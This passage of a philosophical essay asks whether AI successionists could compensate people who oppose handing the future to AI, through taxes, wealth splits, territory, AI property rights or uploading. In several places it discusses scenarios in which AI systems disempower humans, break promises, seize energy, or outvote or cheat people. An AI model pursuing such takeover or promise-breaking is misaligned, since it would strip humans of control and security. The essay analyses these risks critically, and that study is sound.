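where U and V turn consumption into welfare. They call λ = 0 the "Parasite View". AI is only a tool, and whatever it uses up without helping people is waste. They call λ = 1 the "Successor View". AI systems are humanity's descendants, and what they use is their inheritance. Human consumption may then fall to nothing as long as the AIs get enough out of theirs.

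Suppose human welfare would be 100 if people stayed in charge and 0 if humankind ended, and V would be 400 in the AI civilisation that followed and 0 without it. Staying in charge scores 100 and succession scores 400λ, so succession wins if λ is above 0.25. If V were 1 million, succession would win with any λ above 0.0001. With gains as large as successionists expect, then, even slight concern for AI systems would outweigh the loss of all human welfare. At λ = 0, succession loses however large V is. A successionist and a dissenter could therefore agree on every forecast in the model and still reach opposite conclusions, because they chose different values of λ.

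Catalini and colleagues treat λ as a philosophical choice and do not say what it should be. They advise investing in people's ability to check what AI does, which would keep the unwanted work small. Successionists should be wary of borrowing the formula, because the AI consumption in it is what agents use up as they drift from what people asked for. V can be large even if the agents feel nothing. Martin Rees and Daniel Faggella, who care whether the successors are conscious, would have to set λ to 0 for a civilisation of unconscious machines.

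The formula also leaves out the dissenter's complaint. It adds up welfare whether or not the losers were compensated, and in the Successor View's extreme case none are, because human consumption has fallen to zero. Compensating people would mean leaving them something to consume, which would have to come out of the output the AIs were using.

### Losses that a tax can repay

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents another economic model, in which the workers who gain as AI becomes more productive do compensate those who lose. People whose work AI can do, such as translators and routine coders, see their pay fall for as long as AI is taking over their tasks. People who are needed to build AI, such as machine learning engineers, see their pay rise faster than the economy grows. Because total output also rises, a government can tax the engineers enough to keep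 the translators at their old wage and still leave the engineers better off than before. With this transfer, the result is always a Pareto improvement for the workers in the model.

Suppose the translators and the engineers initially earn 50 each in total. AI raises output from 100 to 120, but the translators' earnings drop to 35 while the engineers' rise to 85. A tax of 15 on the engineers, about 18% of their pay, brings the translators back to 50 and leaves the engineers with 70. If output later reaches 200 and the translators would earn only 30 without help, the tax has to raise 20, which is less than 12% of the engineers' 170. Jackson and Kanik find the same pattern: the necessary tax rate starts at zero, climbs, and can later fall as the economy grows faster than the loss.

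The result depends on the assumptions that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, and that they care about their pay but not about the job itself. A translator who loved translating would need more than her old wage to make up for losing her job. If a single company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so a tax on those profits would not be enough to repay the workers, and the government would have to tax the engineers as well.

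Even so, winners could realistically compensate losers this way. The translators' loss is financial and can be measured from their old payslips. They are alive to receive the payment, and a human government collects the tax from people who already have the gains. If the payments stopped, the translators could vote for someone who would restart them.

A handover might meet some of these conditions if humans could reverse it. But the dissenter would lose a say in humanity's future rather than income. Perrier defines a "non-fungible" right as one whose loss no quantity of goods would exactly make up for in its holder's own judgement. If a say in humanity's future is like that for some dissenters, even a tax that gave them all of AI's earnings would leave them worse off. For dissenters who would accept payment, the successionist would have to find out how much would be enough and whether the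 dissenters could still enjoy it after the handover.

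## A guaranteed lavish life as compensation

The most generous offer successionists could make is a handover in which everyone stays alive and every dissenter becomes extremely rich. The winners would then actually compensate the losers, which Kaldor's test does not require. They could also pay dissenters far more than their reservation prices, which would answer Nozick's complaint that full compensation leaves the whole surplus with the taker.

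### One ten-thousandth of everything

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) begins with the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person, need no house or food, and feel pleasures more intense than any that evolution gave humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

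Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving humans all resources, giving super-beneficiaries all resources, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find the split at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world far richer.

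If total wealth grew a millionfold, humans' 0.01% share would be 100 times everything people own today. Households now own roughly $500 trillion, so humans would have $50 quadrillion, or about $6 million for each of 8 billion people. That is less than the $50 million the nurse wanted, but the fund could pay her in full if most people asked for less. If wealth grew only a thousandfold, however, the split would leave people with a tenth of what they own now.

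The 90% estimate also depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth. Suppose each tenfold increase adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If wealth grows a millionfold, humans get six such increases if they keep everything but only two if they keep 0.01%, so keeping 0.01% gives them a third of the possible gain. For that share to give them 90% of the gain, wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10^40, which would give them 36 of 40 possible increases. Much less growth would satisfy someone who had no use for more than $6 million.

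Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge. Suppose a person rates humans owning everything at 100, digital minds owning everything at 0, and the split at 90. If the person thinks the first two outcomes are equally likely, gambling on them is worth 50 on average, which is less than the split. A total utilitarian facing the same gamble would also prefer the split, so both sides gain by agreeing to it beforehand.

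But the odds are uneven for a dissenter with a veto. If refusing made it 95% likely that humans would keep everything, refusing would be worth 95 and accepting the split would be a loss. The offer looks much better to someone who expects AI systems to take over anyway.

### Near space and far space

An online proposal would divide territory instead of wealth. People who want a recognisably human future would get everything within 1 billion light years of Earth, and people who want to fill the universe with digital minds would get everything beyond that. The compromise in which humans keep the solar system also divides territory, but leaves humans with much less.

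Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if ships from Earth could get as far as 10 billion light years, the human region would be (1/10)³, or 0.1%, of the reachable volume. That is ten times the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's split.

This trade is clever because the two sides want different things. Most people have no plans for a galaxy 5 billion light years away and would lose little by giving it up, while someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would gain nearly everything. Unlike money, territory also gives dissenters a place where humans still make the laws.

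A guaranteed lavish life in near space would not satisfy people who care about what happens in far space. An abolitionist would not accept slavery abroad in return for freedom at home, and the offer would be worse if the other country were larger. Likewise, someone who believed that digital minds would suffer in far space would not accept a pleasant home in near space as compensation. People inside the human region would also disagree about how much power to give AI there, and some would be outvoted.

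Somebody would first have to build AI systems capable of settling the universe. A dissenter may not want to risk the human region by trusting those systems to respect its border.

### What wealth does not restore

Assuming for now that everyone keeps the bargain, the handover would leave a dissenter who mainly feared poverty no worse off. Whether it would do the same for other dissenters depends on what they would lose, because some losses are hard to compensate.

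A guaranteed lavish life can still leave people without self-government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes among its catastrophes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction. This counts as permanent disempowerment if humans have lost that influence and have no realistic way to get it back, and a guaranteed fortune changes neither condition.

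Giving dissenters a territory would do more, but a comparison in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests its limits. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists in North America make more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. Humans in a region surrounded by AI civilisation might live in a similar way. Many dissenters might be content with that if they had only wanted a say in how their own communities were run.

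Status is another such good. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the pleasure people take in relative status, or in power over others, is inherently scarce. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer, nobody's relative status rises. Some people compare themselves only with other humans and might not mind being overtaken by AIs. No grandmaster can beat the best chess programs, but people still care who the human world champion is. Others would mind losing status, as some European aristocrats did when industry made them richer but less important.

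A successionist can reply that nobody deserves compensation for losing a privileged rank. That is a reasonable moral view, but anyone who leaves out people's snobbish preferences is no longer claiming that the handover is a Pareto improvement.

The loss of useful work is also difficult to compensate. Successionists could pay a surgeon to keep operating after robots did it better, but she would know that her patients were worse off for it. They could offer her interesting hobbies instead, which might be enough for some surgeons. However, robots could also replace her in a world that humans still governed. Successionists would owe her only for what the handover itself took away, which might not include her job.

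People may also want to live in a world they can understand. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems could write laws too complex for humans to follow without AI help, and run financial markets too fast for humans to take part in. Most people don't understand the tax code now, but they can hire an accountant who does, and elected politicians can make officials explain it. After a handover, the same kind of systems that made the decisions would also explain them. A rich dissenter could buy any number of explanations but would have no independent way to check them.

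Some dissenters care above all about the survival of humankind, which a private fortune does not secure either.

### Why AI systems might respect human property

A dissenter who is willing to take the money still needs a reason to believe the payments will continue. No human court could enforce them after a permanent handover, so the AI systems would need their own reasons to leave human property alone.

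In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that if AIs outcompete humans at all work, everything people own will depend on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights. He concludes that AIs need a stake in that system too. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) similarly argues that AIs with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly, so they would have less reason to deceive people or escape from them.

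Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, put the argument into game theory. They imagine that humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone, with these payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000. A peace treaty would not help, because if the AIs broke it, there might be no court left to hear a lawsuit and perhaps no humans left to file one.

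Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs instead make many small contracts, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce deals of that size. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, which is more than either could get by attacking. They would give AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that AIs have something to lose.

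The promise of a lavish life is much more like the treaty than like the vaccine contract. It is a single huge commitment, and if the AIs broke it, dissenters would have nobody to complain to. Dissenters would also have nothing more to give after the handover, so the promise isn't an exchange.

The model also assumes that an attacker's total is always 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, an AI would do better to trade for as long as humans were useful and then attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on there being no fixed last round. They also leave out discounting because, they say, it would generally just mean more rounds were needed. But if each deal counted for 0.1% less than the one before, the total from trade could never exceed 3,000, and attacking would yield more however long trade continued.

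Trade can continue only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think that could be a long time, even if AIs become better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do them. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, because human labor doesn't use up chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might instead do best to take the power supply and let humans starve, because humans use energy too.

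Even in the good case, the AI would pay humans what their work was worth to it, which might be far less than the fortune they were promised. A lavish life also uses more energy than a modest one. Salib and Goldstein describe AIs that own property under human law. They would deny AIs the right to freely copy or improve themselves, and they think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary. A handover would remove the human government meant to impose those limits.

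Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, defends a version that does not require humans to be useful. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs would avoid taking human property even if it were easy, because each would fear losing its own property next. In the podcast interview *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he gives the example of Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide that property among themselves, but then nobody would feel that their property was safe, and people would have less reason to work. He also cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation does not explain the whole collapse.

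Daniel Filan, the host, objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, whereas AIs could cut out everyone who produced nothing. Assadi answered that AIs would become obsolete too. If there were several kinds of AI, the weakest would see that it was next in line after humans and would not want a rule that let others take property from the useless.

### Property law without humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply to this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief. AIs might also be able to establish trust in ways humans couldn't, by inspecting each other's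 minds for honesty or jointly building a new AI that they trusted. If one AI came to dominate the rest, it would no longer need their trust.

Assadi has a partial answer to the example of the hens, because an AI may well expect to become obsolete, whereas no farmer expects to become a hen. But history supports Yudkowsky and Soares. American courts that protected the property of settlers and railway companies also let Congress override the Cherokees, and the settlers did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next. They distinguished themselves from the people they were dispossessing. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans in the same way, even more easily if engineers could keep upgrading old AIs so that they never became obsolete.

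The small size of the human share gives it some protection. Even if AI systems were certain to win a fight with humans, they would gain only the 0.01% of wealth that humans owned, so attacking would not be worth it if the fight destroyed more than that. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could increase the losses from a fight with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. To rely on this, humans would have to keep the system working against much cleverer opponents for as long as they wanted to be paid. They would also have kept considerable power, so the handover would not be complete.

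AIs could also take human wealth without breaking any property law. A retired couple might own their house outright in a country with a 5% annual tax on the value of land. If an AI company would pay $100 million for their land to build a data centre, the couple would owe $5 million a year to stay in their home. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities, even as the economy grew. A share of all resources would protect the couple better than a fixed income in dollars, but only as long as the AIs did not change the share.

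Digital minds could vote to change the guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom note that with equal political rights, they would soon be a huge majority and control both property law and payments to the poor. An equal income for everybody would not save humans, because it would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be far less than a human needs.

Humans also couldn't expect the leverage that citizens usually have over governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to one that lives on oil money and can ignore its people because it doesn't need their taxes. If the state also pays everyone's income, people depend on a state that no longer needs them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, but the proposal relies on humans keeping the power to vote and regulate AI, which dissenters would lose in a handover. In *Post-AGI Economics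 As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit more broadly criticises economists who assume that the basic structure of society will stay the same after AI can do all human work.

The AIs might even have moral reasons to stop paying. If there were 10,000 digital minds for every human, a 0.01% share would give each human about as much as each digital mind. If there were a quadrillion for every human, as in Bostrom's estimate, each human would get about 100 billion times as much as each digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such a privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also point out that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to give super-beneficiaries everything once they exist, even if humanity perishes.

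Such a guarantee is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who wants to hand over only to AIs that change their values in response to good arguments. If those AIs became convinced utilitarians, they might decide that the dissenters' money would do more good elsewhere. Most other moral theories give promises more weight, so a reflective AI might well keep its word, but nobody could guarantee beforehand which theory it would come to accept.

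### Minds built to keep a promise

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to imagine a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to stop one side from trampling the other after they have made the bargain. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the bargain and would design later generations to want the same. Laws could also prevent anyone from winning elections by making millions of copies of themselves, for example by requiring the copies to share a single vote.

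They are unsure whether it would be right to build minds in this way. They think the privileges themselves might be acceptable, since people already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They worry more about designing beings to agree. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children to defer to the old.

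Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents can leave their children's genes alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered one, whereas a digital mind could perhaps support the bargain without inner struggle. These are fair points, but a dissenter who objects that successionists never needed her consent may still be uncomfortable relying on minds that were never able to refuse the bargain.

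The commitment would also have to survive for a very long time. If each generation of digital minds had a 99.9% chance of passing it on intact, it would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of lasting 1,000 generations. Engineers can replace software in a day, so 1,000 digital generations could pass in under three years. A majority that checked its successors carefully could do much better and correct mistakes before they spread.

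Humans would first have to build that majority and know that they had succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell a trustworthy design for a superhuman mind from one that would cheat them. If engineers learned to tell the difference, both the guarantee and the general case for a handover would become far more credible.

### What successionists could pay in advance

Nearly all the wealth in the offer would come from AI that does not exist yet, but AI systems under human control could create some of it before the handover. They might cure diseases, build houses and make energy cheap, and dissenters could enjoy these benefits before deciding whether to accept. Dissenters would not need to trust anyone for what they had already received, and they would have good evidence that AI could deliver what successionists promise. But this would also weaken the offer, because dissenters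 could ask why they should give up control to get things they already had. Successionists would have to answer that the remaining gains were mostly for digital minds.

Governments could also give everyone shares in AI companies early on. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with few savings when AI takes their jobs could be unable to support themselves. Shares would help them for as long as companies kept paying dividends to their human owners. After a handover, though, shares would be another promise whose value depended on AI systems enforcing it.

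Land is harder to take away quietly than a stream of payments. Before handing over anything else, people could set up a self-governing territory with its own farms, power stations and factories, and test it for some years. Dissenters there could live without outside payments, but they might still need protection, since the AI systems around them might someday want the land.

Successionists could also spread the handover over many steps, somewhat as Salib and Goldstein break one dangerous bargain into many small ones. Humans might let AI systems run the power grid once everyone had received good medical care, and let them run the courts once the territory was working. If the AIs failed to deliver at any stage, people could refuse to go further. This would protect dissenters until the last step, when they would give up the power to refuse.

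Nobody can pay in advance for the years that follow. A dissenter who already had the cures, the house and the land would still need others to make her medicine and respect her border. She might need this for another 50 years, and her children for longer.

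## Uploading as compensation in kind

If AI succession ends humankind, money can't compensate a dissenter because she won't be alive to spend it. Successionists could then only offer to keep her going without her body. A city that takes a church to build a road can pay for another church, and similarly, successionists could take a person's body and give her a computer to live on. She might also gain perfect health, centuries of extra life and a much faster mind if uploading works, but otherwise they will have killed her and built something that only resembles her.

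### Three procedures

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the results into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to do what it does and take its place, until no original neurons are left. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to create an upload without harming the brain, so the person and the upload both exist afterwards.

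Many people expect the destructive kind to come first, and it is closest to what laboratories already do with animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that mapping a brain down to its synapses means preserving it chemically after death and cutting it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. By September 2026, researchers had mapped the wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, but nobody had uploaded a fly, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) stresses in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

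An upload that felt nothing would be worthless to the dissenter. Chalmers argues that a good enough upload would be conscious. He imagines devices replacing someone's neurons one at a time and asks what would happen to her experience. He finds it hard to believe that it would vanish when a single neuron was replaced. He also finds it implausible that it would fade, because she would then lose her sight or her sense of colour while behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that her experience would probably stay the same. People who think that only living tissue can be conscious will disagree, and will regard uploading as death.

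But a conscious upload could still be somebody else. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin with the same experiences as him would be a different person, and that if someone killed him, the twin's survival would be only some consolation.

### Who wakes up

Biological theories of identity hold that a person lasts as long as her living brain or body does. On these theories, any procedure that leaves no living brain kills her, and replacing the brain gradually only makes the moment of death hard to identify. Psychological theories hold that she lasts as long as her memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way, which they might do in a computer. But if the original survives the scan, both she and the upload continue the same mind, so these theories seem to count two people as one person.

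In Philosophical Explanations, written after Anarchy, State, and Utopia, Nozick proposed a solution. On his closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely, as long as it is close enough. After a destructive scan, that being is the upload, but if her body survives, it is her body. This creates a problem for compensating people with uploads. If technicians destroyed her brain and started two identical uploads, neither would be closer to her than the other, so neither would be her, although she would have survived if they had started only one.

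The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about whether a later person is them. In his view, they have reason to care about psychological continuity instead, and it doesn't matter much if two later beings are continuous with them rather than one.

These are the results for each procedure, if the upload is conscious:

| | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Harmless scan, original killed later |
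|---|---|---|---|
| Biological theories | She dies | She dies | She dies with her body |
| Psychological theories | She survives | She survives | Disputed, because two beings continued her |
| Closest-continuer theory | She survives as the upload | She survives | She is the original while it lives |
| Parfit's view | About as good as surviving | About as good as surviving | About as good as surviving |

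Parfit's own example shows why the last column is the hardest to believe on his view. A machine on Earth scans a traveller and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. Normally the scan destroys the traveller. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit reports that some people see this as just the fastest way to travel, while others think that anyone who chose it would be making "a terrible mistake". In his branch-line case, the scan leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within a few days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who loves his wife, will help to care for his children and will finish the book he is writing.

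Parfit concluded that the traveller has little reason to mind, though he admitted he found this hard to believe. In *The Tale Parfit Tells*, Rupert Read (2015) disputes both the conclusion and the method. He uses *The Prestige*, a novel and film in which a magician's trick depends on a machine that duplicates him.

Most people would say that the traveller is about to die, and the timing helps to explain why the replica doesn't compensate him. It already exists and will live whether or not his heart fails, so he doesn't get it in return for dying. Suppose successionists scan a dissenter harmlessly on Monday, start her upload on Tuesday and kill her on Friday. On Thursday the upload is already running, so she will lose her life the next day and gain nothing in return. She may be relieved that her children will have someone who loves them as she does, but life insurance and an aunt willing to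 care for them would give her the same sort of relief.

### Arguments on both sides

Destructive uploading kills the holdout during the scan instead of after it, and one of Chalmers's arguments is that this change in timing would not let her survive as the upload. He imagines that a harmless scan of a man called Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave seems to have the better claim to Dave's friends and possessions, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave during the scan could turn DigiDave into Dave.

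A closest-continuer theorist can say that it would, because DigiDave would then have no rival. But that makes Dave's survival depend on whether another being exists, which many people find unacceptable. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to say that Dave splits in two and both resulting people carry on what matters about him.

His argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement. Suppose that each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon that works exactly as the tissue it replaces does. After one month he is surely still Dave. If no single step turns him into someone else, he is still Dave after 100 months, when nothing biological is left of his brain. Someone who denies this has to say that one of the steps killed Dave, or that he died gradually. Now suppose the whole process takes hours instead of years, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace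 the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages keep Dave alive. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the same ship, but that a replica built in another yard is a new one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this distinction and argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent as far as identity goes. That should comfort people who are already sure they would survive gradual replacement, but someone who is sure that scan-and-copy would kill her could conclude that gradual replacement would also kill her, slowly.

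In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater thinks Chalmers's case for uploading is unsound. He argues that a mind could move to a computer only if it were something abstract, like a novel, which can exist in any number of copies. The leading theories of identity treat a person as one particular thing, more like a single copy of the novel. Destroying one copy is a small loss while the novel survives in others, so anyone who thinks killing a person is much worse than that has some reason to side with the leading theories.

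Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading, though he would be happy to undergo gradual uploading. This is inconvenient for successionists. Gradual uploading would reassure the most people, but it needs a device for every neuron in a living brain and will probably arrive later than destructive uploading, which frightens them.

Other philosophers are more pessimistic. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 1,000 of whom answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, 27.5% chose survival and 18.4% gave another answer. Philosophers were more evenly divided over a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40.1% choosing death and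 35.2% survival. Yet psychological theories of personal identity were the most popular, with 43.7% support compared with 19.1% for biological theories. Some philosophers probably accept a psychological theory but doubt that a computer could continue a human mind.

Most of the philosophers who answered the poll think uploading is death, so a dissenter who agrees with them is not a crank. A poll can't show whether they are right.

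### A bet at good odds

Many dissenters would be unsure. Suppose one of them thinks it equally likely that she would survive uploading and that she would die. Successionists offer her an uploaded life that she rates at 35 times the value of what remains of her present one. That is about the ratio between the 1,400 years that someone might live after a successful transition to superintelligence and the 40 years left to an average person now, figures that Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If she refuses, she keeps a life worth 1. If she accepts, the expected value is

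0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 0 = 17.5

so she should accept if expected value is what she cares about. She should accept even if she thinks her chance of survival is only 3%, because 0.03 × 35 is still slightly more than 1.

This may be a good reason for her to volunteer. An elderly woman with a painful illness might find the decision easy. But the calculation does not entitle anyone else to make the choice for her. She may bet her own house on a coin toss that could win her 35 houses, but her neighbour may not bet it for her. If the neighbour did and lost, she would be homeless, however good the bet had been. Likewise, if uploading is death, successionists who uploaded her would have killed her without compensating her.

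The calculation would also justify uploading people who are almost certain that it would kill them. At 35 to 1, it justifies overriding anyone who puts the chance of survival above 2.9%. If successionists promised a life worth 35,000 times the present one, that threshold would fall to 1 in 35,000. They could override nearly every objection by promising more, and they would not have to keep the promise if the person died.

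Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Uploading differs from surgery in what the probability measures. If surgeons perform an operation with a 50% survival rate on 1,000 people, about 500 survive, and the surgeons can learn from the deaths. The dissenter's 0.5 probability of surviving an upload measures her uncertainty about a philosophical question that has the same answer for everyone. If a government uploaded 8 billion people by the same destructive procedure, either all of them would survive or none would, apart from individual technical failures. One person deciding for herself can ignore this difference because her own odds are the same either way, but a government has to consider it because it would be risking everyone on a single theory.

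The figure of 35 is also open to doubt. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that whoever controls a computer could secretly imprison, copy, alter or murder the minds inside it. They add that if wars and confiscations happened as often as they have in history, but sped up to match digital life, a mind would have to survive an implausible number of them to live even a normal lifespan. Even a dissenter who was certain she would wake up in the computer might prefer a body that nobody can copy.

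Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively suggest that an emulation of a human brain can "constitute survival", like waking from a coma. But they say that moving a mind from one computer to another need not be objectionable "if consensual". In the good future they describe, everyone gets a fantastically good life and the option of becoming posthuman. They present uploading as something to offer people, as surgeons offer a risky operation.

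### Whose theory sets the payment

To decide whether an upload compensated the dissenter, a court would need a theory of identity. On a psychological theory, successionists would owe her little more than a reliable computer and a pleasant life on it. On a biological theory, the upload would be worth nothing to her, and they would owe her for her death. They would favour the psychological theory because they would owe less under it, and AI systems that ran the courts and wanted her land might favour it too.

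Full compensation depends on a person's own preferences, which suggests using the dissenter's own theory of what counts as survival. A successionist could reasonably object that she prefers to go on living, and whether uploading would let her do that is a question of fact. A man who believes that vaccines are deadly is not worse off for having had one, however frightened he was. Likewise, if uploading is survival, the dissenter's preference will be satisfied even though she expected to die.

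The comparison works only if someone can show that she is mistaken. Nobody can count how many people survive uploading the way doctors count deaths after a vaccination, because the disagreement is about which outcomes count as survival. Even in ordinary medicine, many countries let a competent adult refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds when her doctors are certain that she will die without it. Successionists would be overriding a refusal on far weaker evidence than those doctors have.

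There may also be no fact about whether the upload would be the same person as the biological theorist. Parfit thought that once people know exactly what happens to the body and the mind, asking whether the result is the same person can be an empty question, like asking whether a club that closed and reopened with the same rules is the same club. If he is right, the theorist makes no error when she accepts that the upload would have her memories but still cares that her brain would be gone. Full compensation has to respect that preference, even if Parfit would have advised her to care about something else.

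Either way, her own theory is the one to use, but this brings back the holdout problem. If uploads satisfied only people with psychological theories, anyone who wanted more could claim to hold a biological one. Instructions written years before any offer would be hard to fake as evidence of what someone believed. Chalmers notes that people can already pay to have their brains frozen after death and leave instructions about what to do with them later. Someone who had asked in those instructions to be uploaded could hardly claim afterwards to have always believed that uploading was death. Most people leave no such record, so a court would have to believe some liars or kill some people who were telling the truth.

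### Thanks from the upload

A successionist might reply that the dissenter is frightened now but will thank them once she wakes up in perfect health, remembers her whole life, and sees that she had nothing to fear.

Chalmers expects something like this from gradual uploading. The uploads "will say that everything seems the same", and their friends will believe them, until the idea that the process kills people seems faintly ridiculous. He may well be right about what people would believe, but the upload's thanks are not evidence that the dissenter survived. Suppose she was right that her chance of surviving was 0.5. An accurate upload would thank the successionists just as warmly whether she had survived or had died and been replaced by a new person with her memories, so hearing the thanks leaves the chance at 0.5. DigiDave would likewise wake up and report that the procedure had worked,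 even with BioDave sitting beside him.

Questioning an upload can still expose a bad copy. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions without reproducing anything that went on in the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would remember it or say that it couldn't. A year of such questions could give the dissenter's family good reason to think the upload was accurate. But the more accurate the upload, the more certainly it would answer as she would have, whether or not it was her.

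If successionists destructively uploaded everyone, nobody would be left to disagree. The uploads might all sincerely report having survived, but they would report this even if all the originals had died.

An accurate upload of this dissenter might not thank anyone. It would have her memories and her opinions, including her belief that uploading is death. It could conclude that the woman it remembers being is dead and that it began to exist when she was uploaded. It might still enjoy its life, but any thanks would then come from someone else who had benefited from her death, as an heir might. If it instead woke up convinced that she had survived, it might have changed its mind because everything felt so familiar, or someone might have edited it.

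Bostrom and Shulman warn that people capable of editing digital minds in this way could engineer the minds' consent, and that some changes would remove the wish to reverse them. They suggest, as one safeguard, keeping an earlier saved state of a digital mind and letting it veto later changes after seeing their effects. That could protect a running upload from tampering, but it could not protect the dissenter from being uploaded, because the earliest saved state would already be an upload of a woman who had refused.

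## Death as a loss that payment cannot make good

If an upload is only a copy, successionists who end humankind would kill the dissenter. No award could leave her as well off as before, because she would not be there to benefit.

When courts order payment for a wrongful death, the money goes to the family or the estate. A widow may receive enough to replace her husband's wages, and perhaps something for her grief, but none of it makes up for what he lost.

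Some people would still trade their lives for money if it went to somebody they loved. A man with a month to live might agree to die today in return for $10 million for his daughter, and by his own preferences he would be better off. But if humankind ended, his daughter would die too.

### Not knowing who will die

Governments often approve projects that kill people. A builder may well die during the construction of a long tunnel, and if officials valued that death at the sum needed to compensate the builder, no such tunnel would pass a cost-benefit test. Economists avoid this result by pricing the risk of death instead of the death itself. If 10,000 workers would each accept $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, economists value the one expected death at $10 million.

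Britain's Health and Safety Executive once explained that a figure of £1 million meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000. In the same passage, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes, it warned against confusing the £1 million with the compensation appropriate to the loss of a real person's life.

The philosopher John Broome (1978) thinks that pricing the risk of death takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. In *Trying to Value a Life*, he imagines that a computer has put the names of the people a project will kill into a sealed box. If officials opened the box, they would have to reject the project, because no finite sum could compensate the people named. If they left it shut, everyone would face only a small risk and accept a small payment, so the officials would approve the project, even though it would kill the same people.

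In another of his cases, a government wants to close the only clinic that treats a rare and fatal disease. Officials know who has the disease but have not told the patients. As long as the patients don't know, the government can cheaply compensate everybody for the chance of having the disease. The same method favours a project that will kill 1,000 unknown people over one that will kill a single person whom officials can name.

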